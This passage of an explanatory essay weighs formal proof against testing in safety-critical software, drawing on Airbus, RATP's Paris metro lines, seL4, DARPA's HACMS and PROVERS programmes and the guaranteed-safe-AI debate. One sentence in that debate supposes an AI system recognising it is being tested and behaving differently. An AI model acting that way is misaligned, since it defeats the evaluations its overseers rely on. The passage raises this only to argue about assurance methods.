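The completeness check cannot find a requirement that nobody thought of. The DMA contract covers every value of the register but sets no limit on how long a transfer may last. If the circuit stayed busy forever, the function would correctly keep returning BUSY. Another part of the program would need a time limit, and only someone who understood the driver's purpose would notice if it was missing.

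The search for extraneous code also depends on people, because DO-333 requires a review or a non-formal analysis. A proof that the function always returns the right answer cannot detect unreachable lines, because it remains valid whatever those lines contain. Airbus has an independent reviewer read the source code to look for them.

### What Airbus gained

Airbus has used unit proof on parts of the critical software for the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra checks on compiled code. They attribute much of the saving to maintenance, because the tool can repeat the proofs automatically after a change.

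The company later set out to extend the method to all its new avionics software and to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues acknowledge that it had not met this target. They were "very confident" of a 50 per cent gain on two medium-sized projects but had no definite measurements yet. That gain would apply only to design and unit verification, so if these made up 40 per cent of a project's cost, halving them would save 20 per cent of the total.

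*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) gives more detailed results. After two years, about 60 developers on three projects had written 3,315 C functions and proved 98.5 per cent of them. They tested the rest, along with 230 routines in assembly language, which the proof tool cannot handle. Proof had therefore replaced unit tests for about 92 per cent of all the routines. Developers had to add information about loops for 10 per cent of the C functions and guide the proof by hand for 2.3 per cent.

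These are high proportions for ordinary development teams, whose members each received 12 days of training. Airbus has made the process mandatory for new avionics software developed in-house. But the 2019 results include no cost figures, only the statement that the projects kept to their schedules and the expected benefits had appeared. All the numbers come from Airbus, and none of the accounts compares a program developed with unit proof against the same program developed with unit tests.

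The 2019 account also lists problems. Developers sometimes split the software into too many small functions. This could make each proof easier while leaving more connections between functions for integration tests to check. They also sometimes wrote the code before the contract. A contract copied from finished code may repeat the code's mistakes, and the proof would then not detect them.

### Robustness proofs at Dassault

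Dassault Aviation used proof for a different purpose, to show that the flight control software of its Falcon business jets is robust, meaning that it still works correctly when given abnormal inputs. A group at the company has experimented with this since 2004. A typical program has about 50,000 lines of C, generated automatically from a graphical model.

The model contains a few hundred assertions, conditions that must always be true for the program to work correctly. About 90 per cent of them limit a value to a range, for example by requiring that the input to a square root function not be negative. To check that assertion, an analyst gives the abstract interpretation tool a range of sensor readings wide enough to include abnormal ones, and the tool checks whether a negative number can ever reach the function. This method proved about 85 per cent of the assertions, and analysts used theorem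 provers for the rest.

The setup takes about a person-month of expert work, as much as checking the assertions by hand for one release. The company therefore saves nothing on the first release but about a person-month on each later one, because the engineers can rerun the analysis with little effort. A major change to the algorithms may require the expert to return.

Moy and Ledinot present this as a replacement for robustness testing, but Dassault had never done that testing on these assertions. It had judged that designing tests to break them would be expensive and inconclusive, and had relied on engineers to argue that the assertions could not fail. The proofs replaced that human analysis. They are good evidence that proof can handle tasks poorly suited to testing, but they are not evidence that Dassault ran fewer tests.

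### The faults that tests missed in SACEM

RATP, the Paris transport operator, turned to proof after problems with SACEM, a computerised train control system for a regional line. *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) recounts that trials on the track revealed unsafe behaviour after the developers had finished validating the software by testing. Experts then built a mathematical model of the finished code and tried to prove it safe.

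*Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* (Dmitrieva, 2014) reports that proof found ten unsafe bugs that the tests had missed. Bonvoisin's slides for *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* list about 20 unsafe scenarios. One bug can cause several scenarios, which may explain the difference. Either count is strong evidence that proof can find dangerous faults in code that has passed its planned tests. The case is also evidence for testing on the real railway, because those trials first exposed the problem.

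The developers corrected the faults before SACEM entered service in 1989. Bonvoisin reports that RATP had detected no unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation. One installation running day and night for that long would accumulate about 228,000 hours. By the formula for failure-free tests, this would support a claim of at most one dangerous failure in 76,000 hours. With a hundred trains running day and night, the claim could be one in 7.6 million hours. The record is excellent but far too short to confirm a target such as one failure in a billion hours.

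### Refinement in the B method

Jean-Raymond Abrial, one of the experts who examined SACEM, invented the B method, in which engineers prove a program correct while they are writing it. They begin with an abstract specification and add detail in steps called refinements. At each step, a tool generates proof obligations, statements the engineers must prove to show that the more detailed version does only what the previous version allows. The last version is simple enough for a tool to translate it directly into a programming language such as Ada.

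A small example shows how this works. Suppose that software has to decide how far a train may go. The track ahead consists of *n* blocks, numbered from the train onwards, and the software must choose the number *t* of blocks that the train may enter. The specification is:

*Choose any* t *from 0 to* n *such that blocks 1 to* t *are all free.*

This does not include a method for finding *t*, and it allows more than one answer. If the first occupied block is number 4, then 0, 1, 2 and 3 are all acceptable. A refinement adds the method:

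*Start with* t *= 0. While* t *is less than* n *and block* t *+ 1 is free, add 1 to* t*.*

To prove that the method meets the specification, the engineer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that remains true however many times the loop has run. Here the invariant is "blocks 1 to *t* are all free". At the start *t* is 0, so there are no blocks to check and the statement is true. Each pass adds one block, but only after the program has found it free, so the statement stays true. It is therefore still true when the loop ends, and the final *t* is one of the answers that the specification allows. If a programmer had mistakenly started with *t* = 1, the engineer could not have proved that the invariant was true at the start, because block 1 might be occupied.

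Such a proof is useful only if the specification differs from the code. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the specification already contained the algorithm, the proof would only check the algorithm against a copy of itself. But an abstract specification can leave out things that matter. A program that always chose *t* = 0 would also meet the specification above, because its trains would never move and so would never collide. A test that tried to run a train would reveal this at once.

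### Météor, the driverless line 14

RATP paid for the development of an industrial B tool from 1993. It required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use the B method for Météor, the project that became line 14. The line's safety software keeps trains apart by giving each automatic train a point on the track that it must not pass. The software uses track sensors and position reports from the trains to determine which blocks are occupied.

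Lecomte and colleagues, who work for the tool's vendor ClearSy, report that the project had more than 110,000 lines of B, which the translator converted into 86,000 lines of Ada. The developers proved all 27,800 proof obligations. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (Mentré, 2014) adds that 8.1 per cent of the proofs required human guidance, which took 7.1 person-months. At 20 working days a month, that is about 16 of these proofs per person per day. The code for an airport shuttle at Roissy, completed in 2006, was almost twice as long, but only 3.3 per cent of the proofs needed guidance, which took 4.6 person-months.

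Interactive proof is only a small part of the work of using B. Of the 55 person-months Mentré lists for the Canarsie line in New York, 28 went into turning the software requirements into formal ones, and nine each went into refinement, interactive proof and functional testing.

Dmitrieva, who worked in RATP's software safety laboratory, credits B with removing the need for unit and integration tests on Météor and with helping the supplier deliver safe software at the first attempt. Boulanger and Gallardo (2000), in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, confirm that the supplier had reduced its three stages of testing to functional tests alone, which check whether the complete software for a piece of equipment meets its specification.

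RATP also ran its own tests, because its policy was to validate safety software independently of the supplier and by different methods. Boulanger and Gallardo describe more than 5,000 tests on benches that combined the real equipment with a simulated railway. During development, RATP's engineers made 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety software, across three versions of three applications. The supplier corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before releasing the final version.

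These findings are hard to reconcile with the best-known claim about Météor. Lecomte and colleagues write that nobody detected any bugs after the proof was complete, either in later tests or since the line opened in October 1998. The accounts could both be true if RATP found its anomalies before the supplier had finished the proofs. Some anomalies may also have been errors in the formal specification that the software correctly implemented. Boulanger and Gallardo do not give the causes. Their figures still show that an independent team found many problems in a project that used formal proof from the start, and that the supplier's proofs were not the only reason for the good result.

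The proofs also did not cover the data that describe a particular line, such as the positions of the blocks and the lengths of the trains. The B model was kept generic so that the same code could work with different data. RATP checked the data by reversing the process that generated them and comparing the result with the original descriptions, which revealed a great many errors. Engineers now often use formal methods to check such data too. Lecomte and colleagues say that a typical line has about 100,000 items of data to check against 1,000 rules, and that software has cut the checking time from about six months to a few minutes, not counting the time to write the rules.

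The operating record is good. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that the Météor software had never needed modification since it entered service, and ClearSy claimed more than 25 years of reliability in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024). ClearSy sells the B tool and RATP paid for its development, so neither is neutral. Boulanger and Gallardo's evidence is more credible on this point because they report the anomalies even though the project was RATP's own.

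### Proof after the software is finished

European procurement rules later prevented RATP from requiring the B method, because only two suppliers used it. RATP therefore developed a way to prove properties of software that suppliers had written with other methods. A translator converts the finished code into a mathematical model, and a model checker then tries to prove that the model meets the safety requirements.

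One of Dmitrieva's examples is about points, the movable rails that send a train left or right. The first version of the requirement was that the software must not move the points while a train occupies the zone in front of them. That would have locked the points even for a train waiting at a red signal. In the corrected version, the points stay locked only if the signal is green or a timer is still running. The engineers also had to model how trains and signals behave, and Dmitrieva describes that model as rather complex.

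In another example, from metro line 13, writing a formal requirement exposed a mistake before anyone attempted a proof. The specification required the control software to assume at start-up that cab A was at the front of the train, but the code assumed cab B. The engineer noted the mismatch in the formal requirement and used the value from the code. A proof against that requirement could no longer detect the mismatch, so someone had to decide separately which cab was right.

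Bonvoisin reports that this method has revealed unsafe bugs every time RATP has used it, all of which the suppliers' validation had missed. He also reports that using proof instead of validation tests reduced the total validation workload by about 25 per cent, the most direct figure for this substitution. The first use on a project costs as much as conventional methods, because engineers have to adapt the tools to the supplier's code. The savings come later, when they can repeat the proof after each change. The 25 per cent is RATP's own estimate, without a published breakdown, but it is much more modest than Airbus's target of 75 per cent for a narrower set of activities.

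### Conditions that these projects shared

In all these projects, the requirements were more stable than the code. Airbus, Dassault and RATP all report that proof saves most when engineers repeat it after a code change, and repeating it is cheap only if the property stays the same. For example, the rule that two trains must not occupy the same block still applies however often a supplier revises the program. A change in the requirements means new specifications and often new proofs, and the Canarsie figures suggest that writing the specifications is the most expensive part.

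The projects also had customers or regulators with a strong reason to pay for the work. Lecomte and colleagues observe that the B method has not spread much beyond railways. In their experience, companies adopt formal methods when a standard or a customer requires them, or when the methods speed up a process about tenfold. RATP, as a customer, could initially insist on B, and Airbus already faced heavy verification costs under DO-178.

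Finally, the software worked in surroundings that engineers had designed or could describe precisely. The DMA circuit has a manual that defines every bit of its register. A metro runs on its own track, where sensors detect which blocks are occupied. The sensors can fail, but engineers can list how they can fail and design the system to treat any block whose status is uncertain as occupied.

None of the programs had to learn to interpret its inputs. The loop that counts free blocks could also calculate how far a car may drive along a lane, and the same proof would apply. But the result would depend on how a learned component interpreted the camera images, as in the braking example.

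## Proved separation between components, and what need not be retested

A drone's autopilot often shares a computer with a camera driver, radio software and other programs that nobody has proved correct. Engineers may have proved that the function limiting the drone's height is correct, but the proof assumes that no other program overwrites the function's variables. If a fault in the camera driver could do so, engineers would have reason to retest the height limit after every change to the driver.

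### How a proved kernel contains a fault

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Programs refer to memory by number, and the processor looks up each number in a table that only the kernel can change. If a faulty camera driver tries to write to memory outside its own table, the processor stops it and hands control to the kernel, while the height limiter keeps running. A kernel error can break this separation by putting the wrong memory in a table. In Linux, most drivers run inside the kernel, so a faulty one can overwrite almost anything.

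seL4 is a much smaller kernel that leaves drivers and most other services outside. It keeps a record, called a capability, of each thing a program may use and how. The camera program might have a capability to send messages to the navigation program but none that reaches the motors.

In 2009 seL4's developers completed a proof that its C code behaves exactly as its specification states. Later proofs derive security properties from that specification. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains the two that matter most for containing faults:

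- **Integrity:** a component can change a piece of data only if the access policy allows it to.
- **Authority confinement:** no component ever gains more permissions than the policy gives it, even though programs can pass capabilities to one another.

An engineer can therefore check the policy once and rely on it for as long as the system runs, whatever the components do. Further proofs cover confidentiality and, on some processors, the compiled kernel.

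Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group behind seL4, says the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the group verified 7,500. The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 27 for every verified line of code. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools. About 12 of those went into verifying the kernel itself.

At 300 verified lines per person-year, proving the 87,000 lines of mission software in Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter would take 290 person-years. AI can now do much of this work, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), but in the 2010s proving a whole aircraft's software was infeasible. Using a proved kernel took less work, because engineers could reuse one laborious proof and run unproved programs beside critical ones.

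The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, despite running hundreds of tests on every code change. It has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the code that starts the kernel. The count is zero partly by definition, since a failure caused by a wrong assumption about the hardware does not count against the verified code. But the contrast between verified and unverified code in the same project is still good evidence that the proof reduced defects. The developers still test the verified code to check whether the specification describes what they intended.

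### Contracts between components

Separation cannot stop a component from sending a wrong message through a channel it may use. Contracts deal with this problem. Suppose a drone must never rise above 120 metres, and its software has three components:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | The ground station's signing key is secret | It passes on only signed commands, with requested heights from 0 to 500 metres |
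| Planner | Requested heights are from 0 to 500 metres | Its target height never exceeds 110 metres and changes by at most 2 metres at a time |
| Flight controller | Targets change by at most 2 metres at a time; wind stays below 12 metres per second | The drone never rises more than 6 metres above the highest target so far |

The radio's guarantee satisfies the planner's assumption, and the planner's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption about targets. The drone therefore stays below 116 metres if the key is secret and the wind is moderate.

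Suppose a developer replaces the planner with one that finds shorter routes. The new planner needs a proof that it meets the contract in the table. The proofs for the radio and the controller remain valid because neither refers to the planner's code. But if the new planner changes its target by 5 metres at a time, it breaks the controller's assumption, and the controller needs new evidence too. The other proofs remain valid only if the replacement assumes no more than the old component did and guarantees at least as much.

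In a real drone, the planner would also rely on the controller for height readings, so each would depend on the other's guarantee. This reasoning is not circular if each guarantee depends only on what the other component did at earlier steps. Engineers can then prove that both guarantees hold at the first step, and that they hold at each later step if they held at every step before it.

In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe AGREE, a tool that checks whether contracts fit together in this way and produces a counterexample if they do not. They used it to check that the Little Bird helicopter would not obey a ground station that lacked the necessary authority. AGREE assumes that the lowest-level components meet their contracts, so developers must establish this by other means, which may include testing. If they establish the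 planner's contract by testing, the conclusion about the drone's height also depends on those tests.

### Shared time and shared hardware

The contracts in the table do not mention time. Suppose the three components take turns on one processor, with the radio using 4 milliseconds, the planner 6 and the controller 8. A cycle takes 18 milliseconds, and the controller's proof assumes that it adjusts the motors at least every 20. If the new planner sometimes needs 30 milliseconds for a complicated route, the cycle grows to 42. The controller then adjusts the motors less than half as often as its proof assumes, and the drone may overshoot its height limit even though the new planner has met its contract and the kernel has prevented every forbidden write to memory.

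To keep a slow planner from delaying the controller, the kernel can give each component a fixed time slot and suspend the planner when its slot ends. The planner then delays only its own targets, but the controller's contract must state how old a target may be. The components still share the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and a planner that fills it with map data can slow the controller during the controller's own slot. A device with direct memory access, such as a camera, can also break the separation by bypassing the processor's memory-protection tables, unless separate hardware restricts it.

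The seL4 proofs do not yet settle the timing problem. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* excludes timing channels, through which one component can learn about another from delays, and researchers at the seL4 Summit (2026) said their proof of protection against these channels was still in progress. They were also re-establishing limits on how long the kernel can take on newer 64-bit processors. In a keynote at the same event, Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta argued more broadly that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability", and the slow planner is a simple example of this.

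The argument for limited retesting therefore holds only if the kernel separates the components, the contracts cover every way they affect one another, and the changed component still meets its contract. Suppose a team runs 600 tests on the assembled drone computer, 200 of them on the planner, and also flies 20 test flights. Without separation, a new planner could change the result of any test or flight. If all three conditions hold, the team can skip the 400 tests of the radio and the controller. It still has to run the planner tests, because a planner can meet its contract and still send the drone to the wrong field. It would probably also repeat the flights, which check the drone as a whole, so the saving is small if flights make up most of the cost.

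### The HACMS aircraft

The US defence research agency DARPA tried these methods on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Computerworld put the aircraft project's cost at US$18 million over four and a half years. The researchers began with a hobbyist quadcopter and, according to DARPA (2025), rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code.

The Little Bird is a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Boeing's engineers rebuilt the software on its mission computer, which handles the camera and communication with the ground, in three steps:

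1. They moved the existing software and its Linux operating system into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on seL4. This gave no extra protection by itself.
2. They split the software between separate virtual machines, with narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the critical parts as small programs that run directly on seL4, using a language that rules out common memory errors.

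The engineers left the camera software in its Linux virtual machine and assumed an attacker could take it over. They also kept a commercial, unproved operating system on the flight computer, because the outside world could reach that computer only through the mission computer.

The proofs covered selected properties. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, lists memory safety, protection against malformed or unauthenticated messages, and a guarantee that the vehicle would act on the authenticated messages it received. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the link between the kernel proofs and the security analysis of the whole system remained informal.

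DARPA hired professional hackers from the research firm Draper and the security-testing firm AIS (Aviation Today, 2016) as a red team to try to break into the aircraft before the rebuild and after each phase of it. They broke into the original quadcopter in several ways and the original Little Bird within an hour. For the rebuilt aircraft, they received the design documents, source code and compiled programs. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) report in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* that the hackers could not break into the helicopter with six weeks of access. DARPA then gave them control of a non-essential partition, and they could not get out of it. In February 2017 the Little Bird flew with a safety pilot on board during attacks from a compromised USB device and the camera software. The attacks affected some subsystems but not the safe operation of the helicopter.

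Cofer and colleagues report that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. This is strong evidence that the rebuild made them more secure, because the red team had more information than before and still failed. It is weaker evidence that the proofs themselves improved security, because the engineers changed the architecture, the programming language and the communications at the same time. One successful attack on the original quadcopter exploited its unencrypted radio link, and encryption could have prevented that attack without any proof. The security requirements did not cover radio jamming or attackers who had stolen an authorised user's identity.

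### PROVERS

HACMS relied heavily on specialists, and BAE Systems notes that proofs need rewriting whenever the code or specification changes. DARPA's successor programme, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary engineers write and maintain proofs as part of their normal work. *PROVERS* describes a 42-month programme in three phases, with a red team and a separate evaluator. The first phase began in March 2024.

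According to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), the programme's evaluator would record how many classes of properties the teams proved, how usable the tools were, and the percentage of the proof that engineers had to change by hand after each update. DARPA cited a precedent at Amazon, where tools automatically repaired the proofs for an encryption program after 953 of 956 code changes. By the third phase, developers without training in formal methods would have to demonstrate the PROVERS tools themselves.

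*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports an early test in which the aerospace company Collins ran its drone mission software unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a surveillance mission with several drones in a simulation that included the real type of computer, and the drones behaved as they had in an earlier flight demonstration. The software needed several processor cores, but seL4's support for them was unfinished, so two of its applications ran in the simulator instead. The test showed that existing software can run on a proved kernel, but it corresponds to the first step of the Little Bird rebuild. A single virtual machine does not protect the programs inside it from one another.

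*Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, May 2026) describes how a Collins team used AI to help write contracts for the temperature controller of an infant incubator, a standard teaching example. Without special guidance, an AI coding model failed to complete one block of contracts in 33 minutes. With rules drawn from worked examples, the system turned 37 pages of English requirements into more than 40 contracts, and the verification tools confirmed that the code met them. The incubator is far simpler than a drone, and the team plans to try the method on a larger system.

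Other 2026 results presented at the seL4 Summit concern the parts the kernel proof does not cover. Galois, a formal methods company, used a tool that had matured during PROVERS to verify an existing Ethernet driver for a deployed system. Galois replaced the driver's calls to seL4 with simplified stand-ins. Researchers at Kansas State University extended their tools to generate monitors that check contracts while the system runs.

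### Whether the programmes counted tests

HACMS measured whether hackers could break in, and its published results do not include the number of tests that engineers could skip. Its teams flew additional tests to show that the rebuilt aircraft kept their original functions and still responded on time. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* concludes that engineers can develop such systems for "a cost that is lower than traditional testing", but it does not compare test hours or flights.

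The published PROVERS results do not include a reduction in testing either. DARPA is also running pilot projects with the armed services, beginning with the MQ-9 Reaper drone. According to MeriTalk, the Reaper project's goals include streamlined developmental testing. *Provable Security*, a presentation by Shull (2026) at the Pentagon, says that a 2025 assessment of a product built with formal methods found benefits for cost, quality and schedule. The presentation gives no figures and lists defining performance indicators as future work.

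Limited retesting may be most useful in products that need frequent updates. At the seL4 Summit, Philipp Scholl of ABB, which makes control systems for power and transport, presented a design that lets engineers update non-critical software without disturbing certified functions. The design is partly meant to reduce recertification work, but the abstract contains no figure for how much work it saved.

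In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Richards, a DARPA manager, explains that such figures are hard to obtain because when a proof removes a flaw early, nobody can know what the flaw would have cost later. Richards says the measurable gains so far have come from narrow tasks, such as generating test cases automatically, where companies can count the hours saved. Defence contractors also have less reason than Airbus or RATP to invest in better methods, since the government pays them to develop a system and they see a return on those methods only during development. Limiting retesting saves the most during later updates, when much of the benefit may go to the government.

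PROVERS could still provide a direct measurement of whether contracts make retesting unnecessary. DARPA planned eight rounds of requirement changes to exercise the proof tools. In each round, the teams could list the tests they would normally repeat, mark those that the contracts should make unnecessary, and run the marked tests anyway to see whether any fail. Under its published plan, DARPA counts the lines of proof that engineers change by hand, but not the tests they rerun.

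## What a proof assumes and which tests remain

A proof can justify skipping tests only if it shows what the team thinks it shows. Even with a correct proof, a vehicle can be unsafe if a requirement is wrong, the surroundings or hardware differ from the model, or one of the tools has a fault.

A proof can show that a program meets its requirement even when the requirement is wrong. For example, reverse thrust in flight can destroy an aircraft, so designers might require the software to block it until both main landing gear legs carry weight. In a crosswind, though, the pilot may touch down on one leg first, and the other may take several seconds to settle. Software that meets the requirement would block reverse thrust during those seconds, while the aircraft uses up runway. Similar logic delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust on a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in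 1993.

In the earlier example, the braking rule's model of the surroundings assumes that the obstacle is stationary. At 30 metres per second, the car starts to brake 91 metres away and needs up to 90 metres and 5.5 seconds to stop. A cyclist riding towards it at 5 metres per second covers 27.5 metres in that time, so the two collide even on a dry road with perfect brakes.

The rule also depends on the hardware. Suppose the radar's manual specifies a new distance in every cycle, but the radar sometimes repeats an old one for 0.2 seconds. At top speed, the car is then up to 6 metres closer to the obstacle than the program calculates, which exceeds the one-metre margin.

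Tools can fail too. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) warns that an incorrect compiler can undermine Airbus's proofs about its fly-by-wire software, which turns the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus guards against this by separately checking the compiled code.

### Where the bugs were in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for such errors in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Each system keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. The developers had written computer-checked proofs that the code's protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, were correct. Fonseca's team read the code, ran it with network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs.

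| Place | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code between the proved program and the operating system | 11 | A server assumed that each request arrives in one piece, and crashed when one did not |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, a build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A check that a photo had arrived tested something already known to be true |
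| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The team spent more than eight months searching, and looked specifically for protocol bugs. In four widely used systems without such proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

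One of the 11 interface bugs was possible because the proof covered a function's answer but not the memory it needed. A tool had generated the function's code from the proved program. The function listed the entries that a recovering computer had missed, calling itself once for each entry. When the computer was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and the server crashed.

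The team also tested a specification by deliberately breaking the program. IronFleet's server recognises a repeated request and carries it out only once. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. On a drone, a similar fault could turn a repeated command to climb 10 metres into a climb of 20. IronFleet's developers replied that this was not a bug because they had never meant the specification to cover repeated requests, but someone relying on the proof could easily have assumed that it did. Engineers can run the same test on any proved program by removing a safety feature. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification does not require that feature.

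Fonseca and colleagues then built a test kit that skips the proved code and tests the parts around it, usually a few hundred lines. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding those bugs, so that result can't be used to predict how many new ones it would catch.

The compiler study reached a similar result with a different method. Yang's team wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and looked for differences in their output. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including CompCert, the formally verified compiler that Airbus uses.

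CompCert had six bugs that silently produced wrong programs, all in its front end, an unproved part that reads the C code. In one case, a function compared −1 with a value that could only be 0 or 1. CompCert got the comparison wrong because it treated −1 as an unsigned number, about 4.3 billion. Two other bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. One of the processor's instructions has a 16-bit memory offset, which can go no lower than −32,768, but the model omitted this limit and CompCert produced an offset of −44,432. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, caught the error.

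Csmith found errors in the middle part of every other compiler tested, but none in CompCert's, which had been proved correct. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no wrong-code errors in its latest development version. By then its main developer had extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly in response to errors that Yang and colleagues had reported in unproved code there.

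Both studies found errors where the proved parts met the code and hardware around them, and none in the proved parts themselves. But these programs depended on only a little interface code and some documented hardware, while a car's software must also deal with the road, the weather and other drivers.

### Checking a model against the running program

Engineers often prove properties of a model of the software instead of the code, and the code may differ from the model. Raft, a procedure that several servers use to agree on the order of operations, has a well-known proof of correctness, but the testing company Antithesis found bugs in every major implementation it tested. Programmers had changed the procedure to make it faster or added features that the proof did not cover.

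Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (November 2026) describes an attempt to close this gap for two libraries in production use. An AI model wrote a formal model of each library from its code, and people reviewed the safety properties. The team then used trace validation, which records the steps a running program takes and checks that the formal model allows each one. Suppose a car's log shows it going directly from cruising to emergency braking, but the formal model allows emergency braking only after normal braking. Either the formal model lacks a step or the program has a bug, and an engineer has to find out which.

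Testing, model checking and trying to write the proof all revealed mistakes, either in a library or in its formal model, so the team kept returning to all three. They stopped when the proof succeeded and every test run agreed with the model. The result covers only the features they modelled. Only tests show that the code matches the model, so the two could still differ in situations that no recorded run included. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't affect the logic.

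Such checks matter more now that AI systems write many of the models. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a benchmark in which models written by leading AI systems were almost always valid in form but agreed with the code only about 46 per cent of the time. When researchers asked for a model of one Raft library, the AI returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper. That model passed every check even though it had little to do with the library.

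### A proof over many possible flights

A similar problem arises with the surroundings, which have no source code to work from. One approach is to leave some details of the surroundings unspecified and prove that the vehicle is safe whatever they turn out to be. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) does this for a drone on a fixed mission. The drone moves across a three-dimensional grid towards its landing point, climbing over obstacles and stepping sideways around no-fly zones. The positions and sizes of up to four obstacles and four zones are unknowns. A solver searches for values that would make the drone hit something, enter a zone, run out of battery or fail to land in time. It returns either such values or a proof that none exist within the chosen ranges.

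The study's ranges for obstacles away from the route allow about 50 quadrillion ways to place just two obstacles and two zones, too many to simulate. The solver ruled out a failure in all 3,643 queries of this kind on a grid 100 units a side, taking at most ten seconds for each.

These results are less impressive than they look. In the safe case that the study describes in detail, every obstacle has a *y* coordinate of at least 38 and the drone never goes beyond 28, so a sketch would have been enough to show that the drone would not hit them. With obstacles near the route, all 3,526 queries on the same grid found a failure. A query finds a failure if even one arrangement of obstacles is dangerous, so this result does not show how many of them are.

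The model is also simple. Obstacles do not move and the drone has no speed. Every step uses the same amount of charge, so a headwind cannot drain the battery faster. The solver checks the drone's position only at grid points and could miss a power line between two of them. Ul Ain and colleagues chose these simplifications because they wanted to check the mission's rules before anyone had picked a drone. A single flight in a strong wind could show that the battery assumption is false, although no flight test could cover all 50 quadrillion arrangements.

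### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious form of the proposal would put everything that matters about the outside world into the proof. David Dalrymple and colleagues call it guaranteed safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), and it has three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
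- **Verifier:** a tool that produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a probability. Suppose the specification for the braking car allows at most one collision in 10,000 emergency stops. The world model states that at most one emergency stop in 10,000 happens on a road too slippery for the braking proof. If the other assumptions hold, then

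P(collision) ≤ P(road too slippery) + P(collision on a road with enough grip)

The braking proof makes the last term zero, so the car meets the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide this kind of assurance against an adversary, who may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. An AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This is a good argument for proof only if the world model includes what the adversary can do. The security requirements for the HACMS helicopter, for example, did not cover radio jamming.

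*Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, goes further and claims that engineers can precisely model "physical, digital, and social systems" and then set provable limits on what an AI system can do in them. Drones, for instance, would not take off without a proof that the flight was safe.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both papers, objects that nobody can model the physical world well enough for this. No proof can show that its symbols match the world. Dickson's best evidence is what engineers do now. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a formal tool to check the design of a computer that helped to guide the landing. They did not try to prove that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer's transistors would work. Dickson also cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software,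 which implies that the rest would remain even if the software were perfect.

Even with perfect laws of motion, a prediction requires initial conditions. For a car, these include the grip of the road around the next bend and what the driver ahead is about to do. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote and propose inferring the missing facts from data, with caution about what remains unknown. Dickson adds that a buyer would have to keep inspecting the machine to know that the proof still describes it. For example, a car's brakes may no longer meet the proof's assumptions after two winters, even if they did at the factory.

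In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits are fundamental and cites a proof that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This objection is weaker, because solvers routinely handle large NP-complete problems.

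Omohundro's main reply to Dickson is that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, rather than having to verify whatever they already have. Paris metro line 14 supports this, since a fairly simple model was accurate enough for its closed track. A similar approach could work on a farm or in a warehouse, but much less so on a public road.

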